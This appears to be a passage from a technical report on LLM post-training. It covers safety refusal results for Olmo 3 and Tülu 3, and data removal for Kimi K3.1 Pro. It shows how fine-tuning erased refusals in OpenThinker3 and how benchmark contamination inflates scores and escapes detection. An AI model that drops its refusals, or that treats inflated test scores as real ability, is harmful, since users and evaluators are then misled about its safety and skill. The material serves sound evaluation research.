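The rise is surprising because the run had no safety domain. It may have come from the chat data, which included 7,129 prompts from Tülu 3's SFT mix, where about one prompt in eight was for safety. If some of the reference answers used to grade the safety prompts were refusals, a longer run would have rewarded refusing many more times. This is a guess based on the data, and the reward on other prompts may have had the same effect less obviously.

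As it improved, the model also refused more of the disguised harmless prompts (7.7%, up from 0.3%), and its XSTest score fell from 93.9 to 91.8. Preference tuning had the opposite effect on the Instruct model, which then answered nearly all the harmless prompts but refused far fewer of the harmful ones. In both cases, the model's general willingness to answer disguised prompts seems to have changed, as well as its ability to tell harmful ones from harmless ones.

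For Olmo 3, Ai2 also held out four safety tests, filling a gap left by Tülu 3. Results on StrongReject, which has 2,294 prompts using 37 kinds of disguise, support the improvement in Olmo 3.1 Think, with its score rising from 80.8 to 90.5. ToxiGen tests whether a model will add to a list of hateful sentences, but it hardly distinguishes between models because almost all of them scored 99.5 or more. On BBQ, which measures social bias with multiple-choice questions, the longer run slightly reduced accuracy, from 88.2% to 85.5%.

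The fourth test, WMDP, measures knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A model's safety score is the share of questions it gets wrong. Olmo 3 Think 32B's score fell from 40.2 after SFT to 32.7 in version 3.1, so by this measure it became less safe as it became more capable. A model can refuse nearly every harmful request and still do badly on WMDP, because the questions resemble an ordinary exam.

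### Training on an ethical framework

Refusal data suits requests that most people agree are harmful. It is less useful for moral questions that the model should answer even though people disagree about what a good answer is. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build training data for a framework of values based on Islamic ethics, theology and law.

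Seven experts worked in three teams for about a year. They wrote questions, compared answers from three models side by side, and rated each answer great, acceptable or unacceptable. They kept a question only if at least one answer was unacceptable, then wrote a better answer or approved an existing one. This produced 2,782 SFT examples in Arabic and English. The same ratings also yielded 5,386 preference pairs with no further work. Experts wrote the preferred answer in 91% of the pairs.

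Sencar and colleagues added the data to an existing recipe for a 4-billion-parameter model with about 2.9 million SFT examples, so the new examples were only about 0.1% of the total. The three team leads compared models on 150 new questions without knowing which model had written which answer. They preferred the model with the new SFT data in 51.3% of judgements and the original in 14.4%; the rest were ties or cases where both models failed. Also adding the preference pairs made a difference too small to distinguish from chance (28.0% against 20.9%).

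A small, targeted dataset can evidently change a model's answers even when it is mixed with nearly three million other examples. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the judges had helped to define the framework and often disagreed about individual questions. The new model's answers were also longer, averaging 340 words against 152, and longer answers tended to win.

The study measured how well answers fitted the framework, not whether the model refused harmful requests. It is still relevant to over-refusal, because the experts counted a generic refusal as a failure when the framework provided an answer. The method would work for other frameworks, but someone has to choose the framework first. There were also only seven experts, and a different group might have written different answers.

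### Removing hazardous material

Developers can keep dangerous material out of a model's training data instead of training the model to refuse, so that it has less to reveal if a refusal fails. Moonshot tried this with cyberattack material for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

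Removing the material therefore had a real effect, but a small one compared with the 48 points the model still gained over its predecessor. Finding a weakness in a program takes much the same skill as finding an ordinary bug, and Moonshot could hardly remove programming from the training data. The method may work better where the danger lies in specific facts with few other uses.

### Whether safety training lasts

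Critics of open releases argue that safety training is easy to undo because anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further. The evidence mostly supports them. Refusals can disappear even when nobody is trying to remove them, as happened on a modest scale in the later stages of Tülu 3's training.

OpenThinker3 7B is a more extreme case. Guha and colleagues made it in 2025 by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on their OpenThoughts3 traces. The Qwen model already refused many harmful requests before this fine-tuning. Ettinger and colleagues tested both models.

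| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | OpenThinker3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 80.1 | 26.7 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 59.0 | 1.8 |
| XSTest | 93.8 | 59.5 |
| Average of six safety tests | 73.4 | 31.6 |

A model that answered every request would score 55.6 on XSTest, so OpenThinker3 had almost stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The training traces contained no instructions to answer harmful requests, but in every example the right response was to solve the problem. The effect of the data can't be isolated, because OpenThinker3 also writes a long thinking trace before answering, which may itself make refusals less likely. Even so, someone deliberately trying to remove refusals could presumably do it with far less data.

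Removing hazardous material should be harder to undo, since someone would have to supply the missing knowledge, not just make the model willing to share it. But according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability, and its weights have been public since 4 November. The removal is at best a partial safeguard for that model.

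The objection is weaker for developers who want to keep a model safe. When Ai2 turned the 7B Think SFT model into Olmo 3 Instruct, another round of SFT that included the three safety datasets raised the safety average from 65.8 to 89.5. Because those datasets are public, a company that fine-tunes an open model for its own product can mix them in and then retest for refusals. That protects the company's users from accidental damage, but it doesn't stop someone who downloads the weights to misuse them.

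## Removing test questions from training data

Ai2 searched its maths, coding and chat data for test questions, as it had done with its safety data, and deleted any it found. Developers call this decontamination. People reword, translate and edit the questions they copy, so a developer has to decide how similar a training prompt must be to a test question before it counts as a copy.

### Four ways to find overlap

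Suppose a benchmark contains this version of the baker problem: "A baker fills 7 trays with 12 rolls each and then sells 59 of them before noon. How many rolls are left to sell?"

The simplest method is whole-string matching, which searches the training data for the complete question. A match is almost certainly a real copy, but the method misses any copy with even one word changed.

N-gram matching looks for short runs of tokens that appear in both the training data and the test questions. OpenAI counted a shared run of 13 tokens as contamination for GPT-3 and a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4, as Yang, Chiang and colleagues note in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023). According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), n-gram matching is the most common method in practice because it is simple and works on very large datasets.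 The results depend heavily on n. If n is small, unrelated texts match by coincidence, and if n is large, the method misses copies with a few edits.

Embedding similarity compares texts by meaning instead of wording. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The developer sets a threshold and flags every pair of training text and test question whose similarity is above it. The right threshold is hard to find, because different questions on one topic also have similar embeddings. On MMLU, Yang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 suited abstract algebra but missed reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions.

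The fourth method adds a language model as a judge. An embedding search retrieves the k training examples most similar to each test question, and a model such as GPT-4 checks whether each example is a rewording of the question. With k = 1, the model checks one pair per test question, or 14,042 pairs for MMLU, however large the training set is.

The methods can give different results for the same data. *Optimsyn* (2026), a study of synthetic training data, used Ai2's decontamination toolkit to compare its validation data with several medical benchmarks. For the PubMed benchmark, whole-string matching gave a contamination score of 0, embeddings 0.003 and 5-grams 0.005.

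### The experiment with rephrased tests

Yang and colleagues tested whether training on reworded test questions still inflates scores. They used a strong language model to rephrase the questions in three benchmarks, and rephrased a question again if an n-gram check still matched the new version to the original. They then trained small Llama models on the rephrased tests.

| Benchmark | Model | Original score | After training on the rephrased test |
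|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 7B | 45.3 | 88.5 |
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 89.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B | 14.6 | 86.7 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 7B | 32.9 | 67.7 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |

GPT-4 scored 67.0 on HumanEval at the time, so a 13-billion-parameter model had apparently overtaken it. Training on translated test questions also raised scores. Llama 2 13B reached 93.7 on MMLU after training on Chinese versions of the questions. Translating HumanEval from Python into C had a smaller effect, and CodeLlama 13B reached only 48.2.

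The MMLU models were trained on the rephrased test 16 times, which is extreme exposure. A real leak might put a few dozen questions among a million other examples. The experiment shows that leaked questions can raise scores even when they are reworded, but it can't show how much an ordinary leak raises them.

The researchers also tested the detection methods on 100 pairs of original and rephrased questions and 100 random pairs. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged pairs that are true matches with the share of true matches that the method flags. A perfect method scores 1. The MMLU columns show the range over three subjects.

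| Method | MMLU, rephrased in English | MMLU, in Chinese | HumanEval, rephrased in Python | HumanEval, in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-grams | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings | 0.805–0.985 | 0–0.179 | 0.938 | 0.774 |
| Language model as judge | 0.940–0.970 | 0.950–0.990 | 0.995 | 0.974 |

An embedding model trained on many languages found the Chinese versions, but scored only 0.111 on English rewordings of US history questions.

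The n-gram scores were zero partly because the researchers had kept rephrasing questions until an n-gram check failed to detect them. The comparison also favoured the other two methods because it used random pairs of questions, which are easy to tell apart. The hard cases in real data are different questions on the same topic.

The judge found rephrased test questions in public datasets that nobody had tampered with. CodeAlpaca, a programming dataset written by an OpenAI model and used for the first Tülu models, contained versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems. MathInstruct, a collection of maths datasets, contained versions of 769 of the 5,000 MATH test problems, and MATH's own training portion contained versions of 79. For example, one test problem asks how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and a training problem asks how many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible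 by 11. Tülu 3 later used that training portion for RLVR, so it may have been trained on a few rephrased test problems.

### Why Tülu 3 still preferred n-grams

The Tülu 3 team cited this result. They tried whole-string, n-gram and embedding-based matching on their own data and found n-grams the most useful. Embeddings could in principle find paraphrases, but the team found it hard to tell paraphrases from prompts that were merely similar. This conflicts less with the 2023 results than it seems to, because random pairs include few such near misses, while a maths dataset and a maths benchmark have many.

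N-gram matching also caught maths problems that differed from a test problem only in their numbers. Yang and colleagues had found such a pair in GSM8K, where a training problem and a test problem give different people's ages but otherwise have the same structure. They left open whether that counts as contamination. A model trained on the first problem can reuse its method on the second without working it out, although the answer is different.

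The Tülu 3 paper doesn't list a language model judge among the methods tried, although a judge is meant to solve the problem the team had with embeddings. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a later search that used a judge and removed about 0.09% of NVIDIA's post-training examples.

### The rule in Tülu 3

The Tülu 3 team applied the following rule to each dataset.

1. They compared test questions with prompts only, meaning the user's turns in a conversation. They often replaced the answers with new ones, so overlap in the old answers mattered less.
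2. A token in the test question counts as covered if it belongs to a run of eight tokens that also appears in the training prompt.
3. A test question matches if a single training prompt covers more than 50% of its tokens. Partial coverage from several prompts doesn't add up.
4. A dataset is contaminated if it matches more than 2% of the questions in any one test, whether a development test or an unseen one.

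The team dropped any dataset that overlapped with an unseen test. If a dataset overlapped only with development tests, they tried training without it. If the model did about as well, they dropped the dataset. Otherwise, they kept it but deleted every prompt that matched a test question.

The baker question shows how the 50% threshold works. It has 24 tokens if each word or number counts as one, and the number 59 is the 13th. If a training prompt is identical except that the baker sells 61 rolls, the two texts share a run of 12 tokens before the number and a run of 11 after it. Every token in those runs belongs to at least one shared 8-gram, so the coverage is 23/24, or 96%, and the question matches.

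If the training prompt instead keeps all the numbers but has "buns" for "rolls" and "by noon" for "before noon", only three of the 24 tokens change. These are in positions 8, 16 and 20, which leaves unchanged runs of 7, 7, 3 and 4 tokens. None of these runs contains an 8-gram, so the coverage is zero. The rule therefore misses a problem with the same answer as the test question, 25, although it flags one whose answer is 23. It also can't match any test question shorter than eight tokens.

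The 2% threshold lets some leaked questions through. A dataset can match up to three of HumanEval's 164 problems (1.8%), or 280 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, without counting as contaminated, and it is then left unchanged. The possible damage from one dataset is small, since memorising three HumanEval problems can't raise the score by more than 1.8 points. But the limit applies to each dataset separately, and Tülu 3's mix had more than a dozen, several of which could each contribute a few different questions.

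Checking only prompts also misses test questions that appear in responses, for example when a user asks a chatbot for practice problems and it replies with ten from GSM8K.

### What the search found

The Tülu 3 team kept cleaned versions of five contaminated datasets. The third column shows how much of the test each dataset matched, and the last column shows how much of that dataset the team removed.

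| Dataset | Test | Test questions matched | Share of dataset removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath-TIR | MATH | 18.2% | 11.3% |
| WildChat, GPT-4 conversations | Do-Anything-Now | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| | JailbreakTrigger | 9.0% | |
| Evol-CodeAlpaca | HumanEval | 70.7% | 3.5% |
| WildGuardMix | Do-Anything-Now | 39.7% | 1.1% |
| | JailbreakTrigger | 19.0% | |
| WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | 8.2% | 0.7% |
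| | HarmBench | 6.3% | |

The share of training examples removed can differ widely from the share of test questions they matched, and the second is what matters for scores. Evol-CodeAlpaca lost only 3.5% of its examples, but those examples matched 116 of HumanEval's 164 problems. By the paper's figures, the team removed roughly 3,900 examples, an average of more than 30 per matched problem. The dataset's makers had used a model to rewrite programming tasks into harder ones, so one copied problem could have produced many variants.

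The high figures for Do-Anything-Now may reflect matching disguises rather than matching requests. The disguises in its prompts can be much longer than the harmful requests they hide. If a WildChat user pasted in the same disguise with a different request, the disguise alone could cover more than half of the test prompt's tokens. Removing those WildChat prompts still makes sense, because the test is meant to measure how a model handles the disguise.

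The appendix to the Tülu 3 paper lists four other contaminated datasets, which the team left out: ShareGPT, DaringAnteater, OpenAssistant 2 and LMSYS-Chat-1M. DaringAnteater, an NVIDIA dataset, matched 30.7% of the MATH test, and OpenAssistant 2 matched 18.3% of AlpacaEval. The paper is inconsistent about DaringAnteater, because its main text names part of that dataset as a source. The worst was LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large log of real chatbot conversations, which overlapped with ten tests. It matched 90.3% of Do-Anything-Now, 75.0% of JailbreakTrigger, 46.5% of AlpacaEval, 17.7% of HumanEval and 10.3% of MMLU. It also matched 18.7% of AGIEval, one of the unseen tests, which was enough to exclude it under the team's rule. The team advise anyone who trains on chat logs to clean them first.

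Memorised answers in the earlier scores could explain why two intermediate SFT mixes scored slightly lower after decontamination. But removing several thousand good maths and coding problems could also lower scores by leaving the model less useful training data. A control run that removed the same number of problems unrelated to the test questions would help to separate the two effects.

### Fewer false matches in Olmo 3

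For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues at Ai2 used the same toolkit on the data for all three post-training stages, again with 8-grams and a 50% threshold, and added two rules to avoid false matches.

The first ignores shared text unrelated to the content of the question, such as common generic phrases. The team inspected matches by hand and decided for each test what counted as irrelevant. This is necessary because different multiple-choice questions can share the same options. Yang and colleagues give the example of two group theory questions that both offer "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True", which is enough text to produce a 10-gram match. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft dealt with the same problem by keeping a list of common 13-grams that its search tried not to treat as matches.

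The second rule, mainly for maths data, ignores an n-gram if most of its tokens are a single character long. The string "(x + 1)(x −" contains eight such tokens and could appear in many unrelated algebra problems.

False matches remove training data unnecessarily. Deleting every problem that contains a common algebraic expression, for example, gives the model less practice without reducing contamination of the benchmark.

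### The decon tool for midtraining

For Olmo 3, Ai2 could also search the base model's training text, which it could not do for Tülu 3. Ettinger and colleagues focused on midtraining because earlier research suggests that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. The long-document stage drew on the same cleaned data.

Midtraining documents are longer and far more numerous than chat prompts, so the team built a faster tool, decon. In the detection phase, it takes n-grams from a document at regular intervals and looks each one up in an index of n-grams from the benchmarks. If one matches, the expansion phase counts how many adjacent n-grams in both directions also match. If the count passes a threshold, the tool removes the whole document.

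Most documents contain no test questions and never reach the second phase. If the n-grams were eight tokens long and the tool checked every eighth position, a document of 8,000 tokens would need 1,000 lookups instead of nearly 8,000. Any exact copy of at least 15 tokens would still contain a checked n-gram. The team set the removal threshold by reading many flagged documents and judging whether the matches were real.

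The first version of decon failed on two reading tests. It missed SQuAD because of an error in preparing the benchmark's text. It also mishandled DROP, where each item is a long passage followed by a short question. Several questions can share one passage, and a question may have too few words to match reliably. The team fixed this by comparing the question, answer and passage separately. A match now depends mainly on the question, with the answer and passage as supporting evidence when the question is short or has been edited. For multiple-choice tests, the tool compares the full text of the answers instead of the letters A to D.

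The settings for both the early and the final version are public, so outsiders can see which documents each would remove.

Much of the contamination that decon found was in existing collections, including FLAN and Nemotron. It was often easy to recognise because the text consisted of the fields of a benchmark item with template text inserted between them. Many of the collections contained a complete validation or test set. FLAN's makers built it by turning existing benchmarks into instructions. Developers compare models on the validation questions of benchmarks like DROP because the test answers are hidden, and FLAN included those questions.

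### What happened to the scores

To measure the effect of decontamination, Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining on 100 billion tokens twice, once with the cleaned data and once with the original versions of the same sources, and tested both models.

Scores on some tests, including DROP, SQuAD and MATH, were substantially lower with the cleaned data, while others hardly changed. LeetCode programming problems had also leaked, but both models scored close to zero on them, so training on them hadn't taught the model to solve them. A multiple-choice version of SQuAD showed no difference either, because it was so easy that both models scored about as high as possible.

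On GSM8K, by contrast, the model trained without the benchmark scored higher, even though Decon had found the complete benchmark in the original data. The developers of Marin, another fully open model, had reported the same effect. They attributed it to the leaked questions and answers being laid out differently from those in the test. A model that has learned to continue a GSM8K question in one layout may do so even when the test requires another. That is plausible, but chance could also play a part, since each condition had only one run. Two midtraining runs of the 32B model that differed only in their random seed were 1.4 points apart on the maths average.

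The scores may have fallen because the model had no longer memorised the answers, which is the purpose of decontamination. But some of the drop could also come from losing legitimate practice with that kind of question. The team had removed every part of every benchmark, including the training portions, which developers normally regard as fair to use. For DROP alone, this meant more than 60,000 training examples. Ai2 removed the training portions because some of its development tests include questions from them to reduce noise.

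The base model's average score rose from 50.7 to 53.1 between the third and fifth versions of the midtraining mix, even though the team introduced decontamination between them. The maths average rose from 48.7 to 57.1. Ettinger and colleagues think these figures understate how much the data improved, because the team had removed the leaked questions only from the fifth version.

*MegaScience* (2025) ran a similar comparison on science datasets for post-training, using a language model to find rephrased test questions. Removing them lowered the overall score for three of the four datasets. The score for SCP-116K fell the most, from 55.3 to 53.7, and the other two fell by less than half a point. Scores for the fourth dataset, NaturalReasoning, tended to rise. The paper takes the drops as confirmation that the method had removed contaminated examples, but a drop of a few tenths of a point might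 equally come from noise or from having less data.

### What the search still missed

Olmo 3's data is public, so outsiders could check Ai2's work. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's SFT data, the Instruct model's preference and reinforcement learning data, and a 1% sample of the base model's training text.

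The Instruct model's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test, so the ZebraLogic scores of the model trained on that data are unreliable. The Olmo team have since corrected the data. Exact copies are the easiest for n-gram matching to catch, so the mistake was probably in how someone applied the tool, not in the matching rule.

The researchers also looked for semantic duplicates, their term for training examples that would teach a model to solve a test problem even if the two share no wording. They took the 100 training examples most similar to each problem in each dataset and had a language model judge the pairs. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of a set of harder problems from the programming site Codeforces. When the researchers ran Olmo 3's published decontamination procedure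 on these duplicates, it removed 5.83% of those for Codeforces and 0.10% of those for MBPP. Combining it with the other methods they tried, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, raised this only to 10.87% and 0.57%.

These figures reflect a broad definition as well as weak filters. For example, one MBPP task asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will include such a function even if nobody copied it from the benchmark.

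Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether such duplicates affect scores, using MuSR, a reasoning benchmark for which they had found no duplicates in Olmo 3's data. They took 10,000 of Olmo 3's SFT examples, replaced 500 with rewritten versions of half the MuSR questions, and trained the 7B base model on the resulting set for ten passes. On the other half of the questions, which had no duplicates in the training data, the model scored 11.4 points higher than one trained on clean data. Two Qwen models gained 9.9 and 11.4 points in the same test.

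The Olmo result is less convincing than the Qwen gains, which appeared earlier. Olmo showed no difference on those questions after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The Qwen gains suggest that training on leaked questions can also help a model answer questions that didn't leak, probably because it learns how that benchmark's problems work. If so, deleting the leaked questions from the test before scoring a model would not fully correct its score.

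In a separate experiment, training on rewritten versions of half the MBPP problems raised the score on the other half from 46.4% to 53.6%, and the score on HumanEval, a different benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Deleting all such rewritten test problems would remove useful programming examples along with the contamination.

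## Detecting contamination in a trained model, 2025 and 2026

Outsiders could find the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data because Ai2 had published that data. Most developers don't publish theirs. Someone who suspects that a Qwen model was trained on a benchmark can't run an n-gram search on Alibaba's files and has to look for signs in the model itself.

### Guessing what a model has seen

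Membership inference means guessing, from a model's probabilities or its answers, whether a particular text was in its training data. Pretraining and SFT both raise the probability a model gives to the text it trains on, so a text with an unusually high probability is suspect. The Loss detector uses the average penalty per token, which SFT also reduces. Min-K% uses only the least likely tokens, because a memorised text should contain few very unlikely ones. LiRA compares the model's probabilities with those of a reference model, and assumes that the investigator has data similar to the training data.

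Each detector gives every question a score, and a higher score means stronger suspicion that the model was trained on that question. To test a detector, researchers train a model on half of a benchmark's questions, hold out the rest, and check whether the seen questions get higher scores. They usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen seen question scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%.

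Suppose a detector ranks six questions from most to least suspicious, and their true order is seen, unseen, seen, seen, unseen, unseen. Pairing each seen question with each unseen one gives nine pairs. The first seen question ranks above all three unseen ones, and the other two seen questions each rank above two, so the detector orders seven pairs correctly. Its AUROC is the share of pairs ordered correctly, which is 7/9, or about 78%.

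### Reinforcement learning weakens the evidence

In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors on models they had deliberately contaminated. They started from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used six benchmarks of hard maths and science questions, including GPQA and two years of AIME. They added half of the questions in each benchmark to the SFT data, each with an answer from a stronger reasoning model.

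Clean SFT raised the Qwen model's average score from about 27% to 38.4%. SFT that included the test questions raised it to 47.2%, so including them inflated the score by 8.8 points compared with clean SFT. It inflated the Llama model's score by 7.4 points.

Developers rarely publish the reasoning traces they train on, so the detectors had to work without them. Wang and colleagues had the model answer each question eight times and averaged the scores of its answers. Half of the detectors were within six points of chance before any further reinforcement learning on clean problems. The table shows four that worked on the contaminated Qwen model, and how they performed after that training.

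| Detector | AUROC after contaminated SFT | AUROC after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 89.1% | 80.1% |
| Loss | 75.5% | 61.3% |
| Min-K% | 75.0% | 61.3% |
| Max-K% | 69.8% | 52.4% |

The fall continued as training went on. Wang and colleagues trace it to a component that many reinforcement learning methods share. Since reinforcement learning normally follows SFT, a developer could remove much of the evidence without knowing that the questions had leaked.

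Contamination still inflated the model's scores after reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues put the remaining inflation at 7.1 points, but they compared the contaminated model with a clean one that had no reinforcement learning. Compared with clean models that went through both stages, the contaminated Qwen model was still 5.0 points ahead and the contaminated Llama model 6.3.

Detection was harder still for models that could already reason at length before they saw the test questions. Contamination raised the average scores of four such models by 2.7 to 11.8 points, but no detector averaged more than 66% on any of them. The models had also become more confident on the unseen half of each benchmark, so detectors that look for a gap between seen and unseen questions had little to find. This fits the MuSR experiment with Olmo 3, in which training on half of the questions raised the score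 on the other half.

### Test questions in the reinforcement learning data

Test questions can also leak into the reinforcement learning stage, though this may matter less. When Wang and colleagues added test questions only at this stage, the Qwen model averaged 39.7%, slightly below the 40.5% it reached with clean data. The Llama model averaged 37.6%, up from 35.4% with clean data. These were short runs, and longer ones could have a larger effect.

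The ZebraLogic case is similarly unclear. Olmo 3 7B Instruct's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during the stage whose data contained the puzzles, and Spiesberger and colleagues think training on them was the likely cause. But the score had already risen by more, from 18.0% to 28.4%, during preference tuning, where they found no copies of the puzzles, so some of the later rise might have happened without the leak.

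Detectors that rely on high probabilities do badly at finding contamination from reinforcement learning, because this training doesn't directly make any given text more likely. However, a model rewarded on a question tends to settle on one way of solving it, and may stick to it even when asked for another. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-Critique, a detector that tests for this behaviour in three steps.

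1. It asks the model the question and takes the answer made of the most likely token at each point. It also records the entropy at every token, a measure of how undecided the model was.
2. It shows the model this answer, asks for a different solution, and records the entropy again.
3. It compares the two sequences of entropy values. If they are very similar, the model probably followed the same path twice, which counts as a sign of contamination.

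The entropy at one token is −Σ p log p, summed over every possible next token, where p is the token's probability. It is zero if one token has probability 1, and 0.69 if two tokens each have probability 0.5. Self-Critique calculates the cosine similarity between the two answers' entropy sequences, which is 1 if the sequences are proportional. It then multiplies the similarity by the shorter answer's length divided by the longer one's. If the similarity is 0.9 and the answers have 400 and 500 tokens, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

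To test the method, the researchers built a benchmark called RL-MIA ("reinforcement learning membership inference attack"). They mixed half of the questions from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 into a large set of maths problems and trained models on the result with reinforcement learning. They also used two kinds of newly generated logic puzzle, Knights and Knaves and SAT, which the models could not have seen in pretraining. The table gives the average AUROC over the four sources.

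| Detector | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | DeepSeek-Math 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 51% | 53% |
| Min-K% | 49% | 42% |
| CDD, which compares repeated answers | 51% | 50% |
| Recall, which adds unrelated text before the answer | 59% | 54% |
| Entropy-Noise, a variant of Recall that uses entropy | 62% | 55% |
| Self-Critique | 70% | 64% |

Self-Critique did best on average, beating earlier detectors by 10 or 11 points. Tao and colleagues report this as a 19% improvement, which is the relative increase. Entropy-Noise, another of their methods, beat Self-Critique on the SAT puzzles with Qwen and on AIME 2025 with DeepSeek-Math.

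The AIME results are imprecise because each year's competition has only 30 questions. With 15 seen and 15 unseen, an AUROC of 72% has a standard error of about 9 points. Stronger evidence for the method is that its AUROC was above 60% on every source for both models. It was also 60% or 61% on Knights and Knaves with a smaller Qwen model, whichever of three reinforcement learning algorithms was used to train it.

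Self-Critique works less well when the test questions had already leaked into the model's pretraining data. Tao and colleagues added half of the GSM8K test questions to a small Qwen model's reinforcement learning data, although many of them were probably already in its pretraining data. Self-Critique worked much better on the questions with the weakest signs of earlier exposure than on a random selection of the same size. It is therefore least reliable on old, widely copied benchmarks.

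The method doesn't need the model's weights. It gave almost the same results with the probabilities of only the three most likely tokens at each position, which some commercial services provide.

### A leak that seems to fade

Real contamination often begins in pretraining. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) tracked the effects of such contamination through both post-training stages. They took four small base models, two from Qwen 2.5 and two from Google's Gemma 3, and trained two versions of each on another 25 billion tokens. One version was trained on clean data, and the other on data that included five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets within the first 2 billion tokens.

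The contaminated copy's scores jumped when it was trained on the test questions. Its lead over the other copy shrank to almost nothing as training continued on other text, so someone who tested the two base models at the end would have concluded that the leak did no harm.

The researchers then trained each copy with either SFT or reinforcement learning, using only the benchmarks' official training questions. The contaminated copies again scored higher, generally by 2 to 4 points. Training on similar questions had revealed an effect of the leaked questions that ordinary scores no longer showed.

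These gaps are small compared with the uncertainty. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so for a model that answers half of them correctly, the researchers' formula gives a 95% interval of almost 4 points either side of the difference. That interval also leaves out variation between training runs. But the gap appeared in nearly all the models and on both benchmarks, which is more convincing than any single result.

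After SFT, the contaminated copies' extra lead appeared only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they were also somewhat ahead on GSM-Plus and HumanEval, which had not leaked. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that reinforcement learning turned part of the leak into a more general skill. GSM-Plus is weak evidence for this because its questions are edited versions of GSM8K's, and a model that remembers the original may find the edited one easier. HumanEval is a better test because its programming problems are separate from MBPP's.

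The gap between the effects on GSM8K and GSM-Plus grew with model size for SFT models but shrank for models trained with reinforcement learning. The leak was artificial, and the largest model had only 4 billion parameters, so larger models could behave differently.

### The dispute over random rewards

In June 2025 a strange result made contamination a central question in reinforcement learning research. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's specialised maths model, with useless or wrong rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from the MATH test, started at 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, rewarding only answers that matched a chosen wrong one raised it by 24.1, and deciding each reward by coin toss raised it by 21.4.

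A coin toss contains no information about which answers are right. The same training did little for Llama and Olmo 2 models, or made them worse. Many groups had tested new training methods only on Qwen models, so some of their gains might have had nothing to do with the methods.

To explain how random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction, Shao and colleagues point to the limits that GRPO places on each change in a token's probability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example with limits of 0.8 and 1.2 times the old probability. Past a limit, only updates that move the probability back still count. A token with a probability of 85% has a lower limit of 68%, but can never reach its upper limit of 102%. Random updates therefore tend to make likely tokens even more likely.

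When Shao and colleagues removed the limits, the steady gains disappeared, although individual runs still rose or fell by chance. In the February 2026 version of their abstract, they attribute the gains to this bias.

The two sides disagreed mainly about what the bias amplified. Wu and colleagues argued that it amplified memorised answers. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems newer than the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the questions exactly and answered 2% correctly.

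Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on long arithmetic expressions newly generated by a program. The model improved steadily with correct rewards but made no reliable gain with random ones. This supports the memorisation account, but long calculations with decimal answers are quite unlike competition problems, so a habit that helps with MATH-500 might not help with these calculations.

Shao and colleagues proposed one such habit, writing Python code in answers. Before the training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. During training with random rewards, the share with code rose above 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", without that training, raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The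 same opening made the Llama models tested perform much worse.

The MATH-500 gain remained when the researchers rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, so code can't explain the whole gain either. Wu and colleagues also found that the usual chat template, the markers placed around a question, lowered the untrained Qwen model's score. Part of the apparent gain was therefore a return to what the model could already do without the template.

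Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside the Qwen model. During training with incorrect rewards, its answers to MATH-500 problems became more predictable to the model, while the full text became less predictable. Llama and Olmo 2 did not show this split. The researchers traced the retrieval of answers mainly to layers 18 to 20, and could strengthen or weaken the effect by adjusting particular neurons there.

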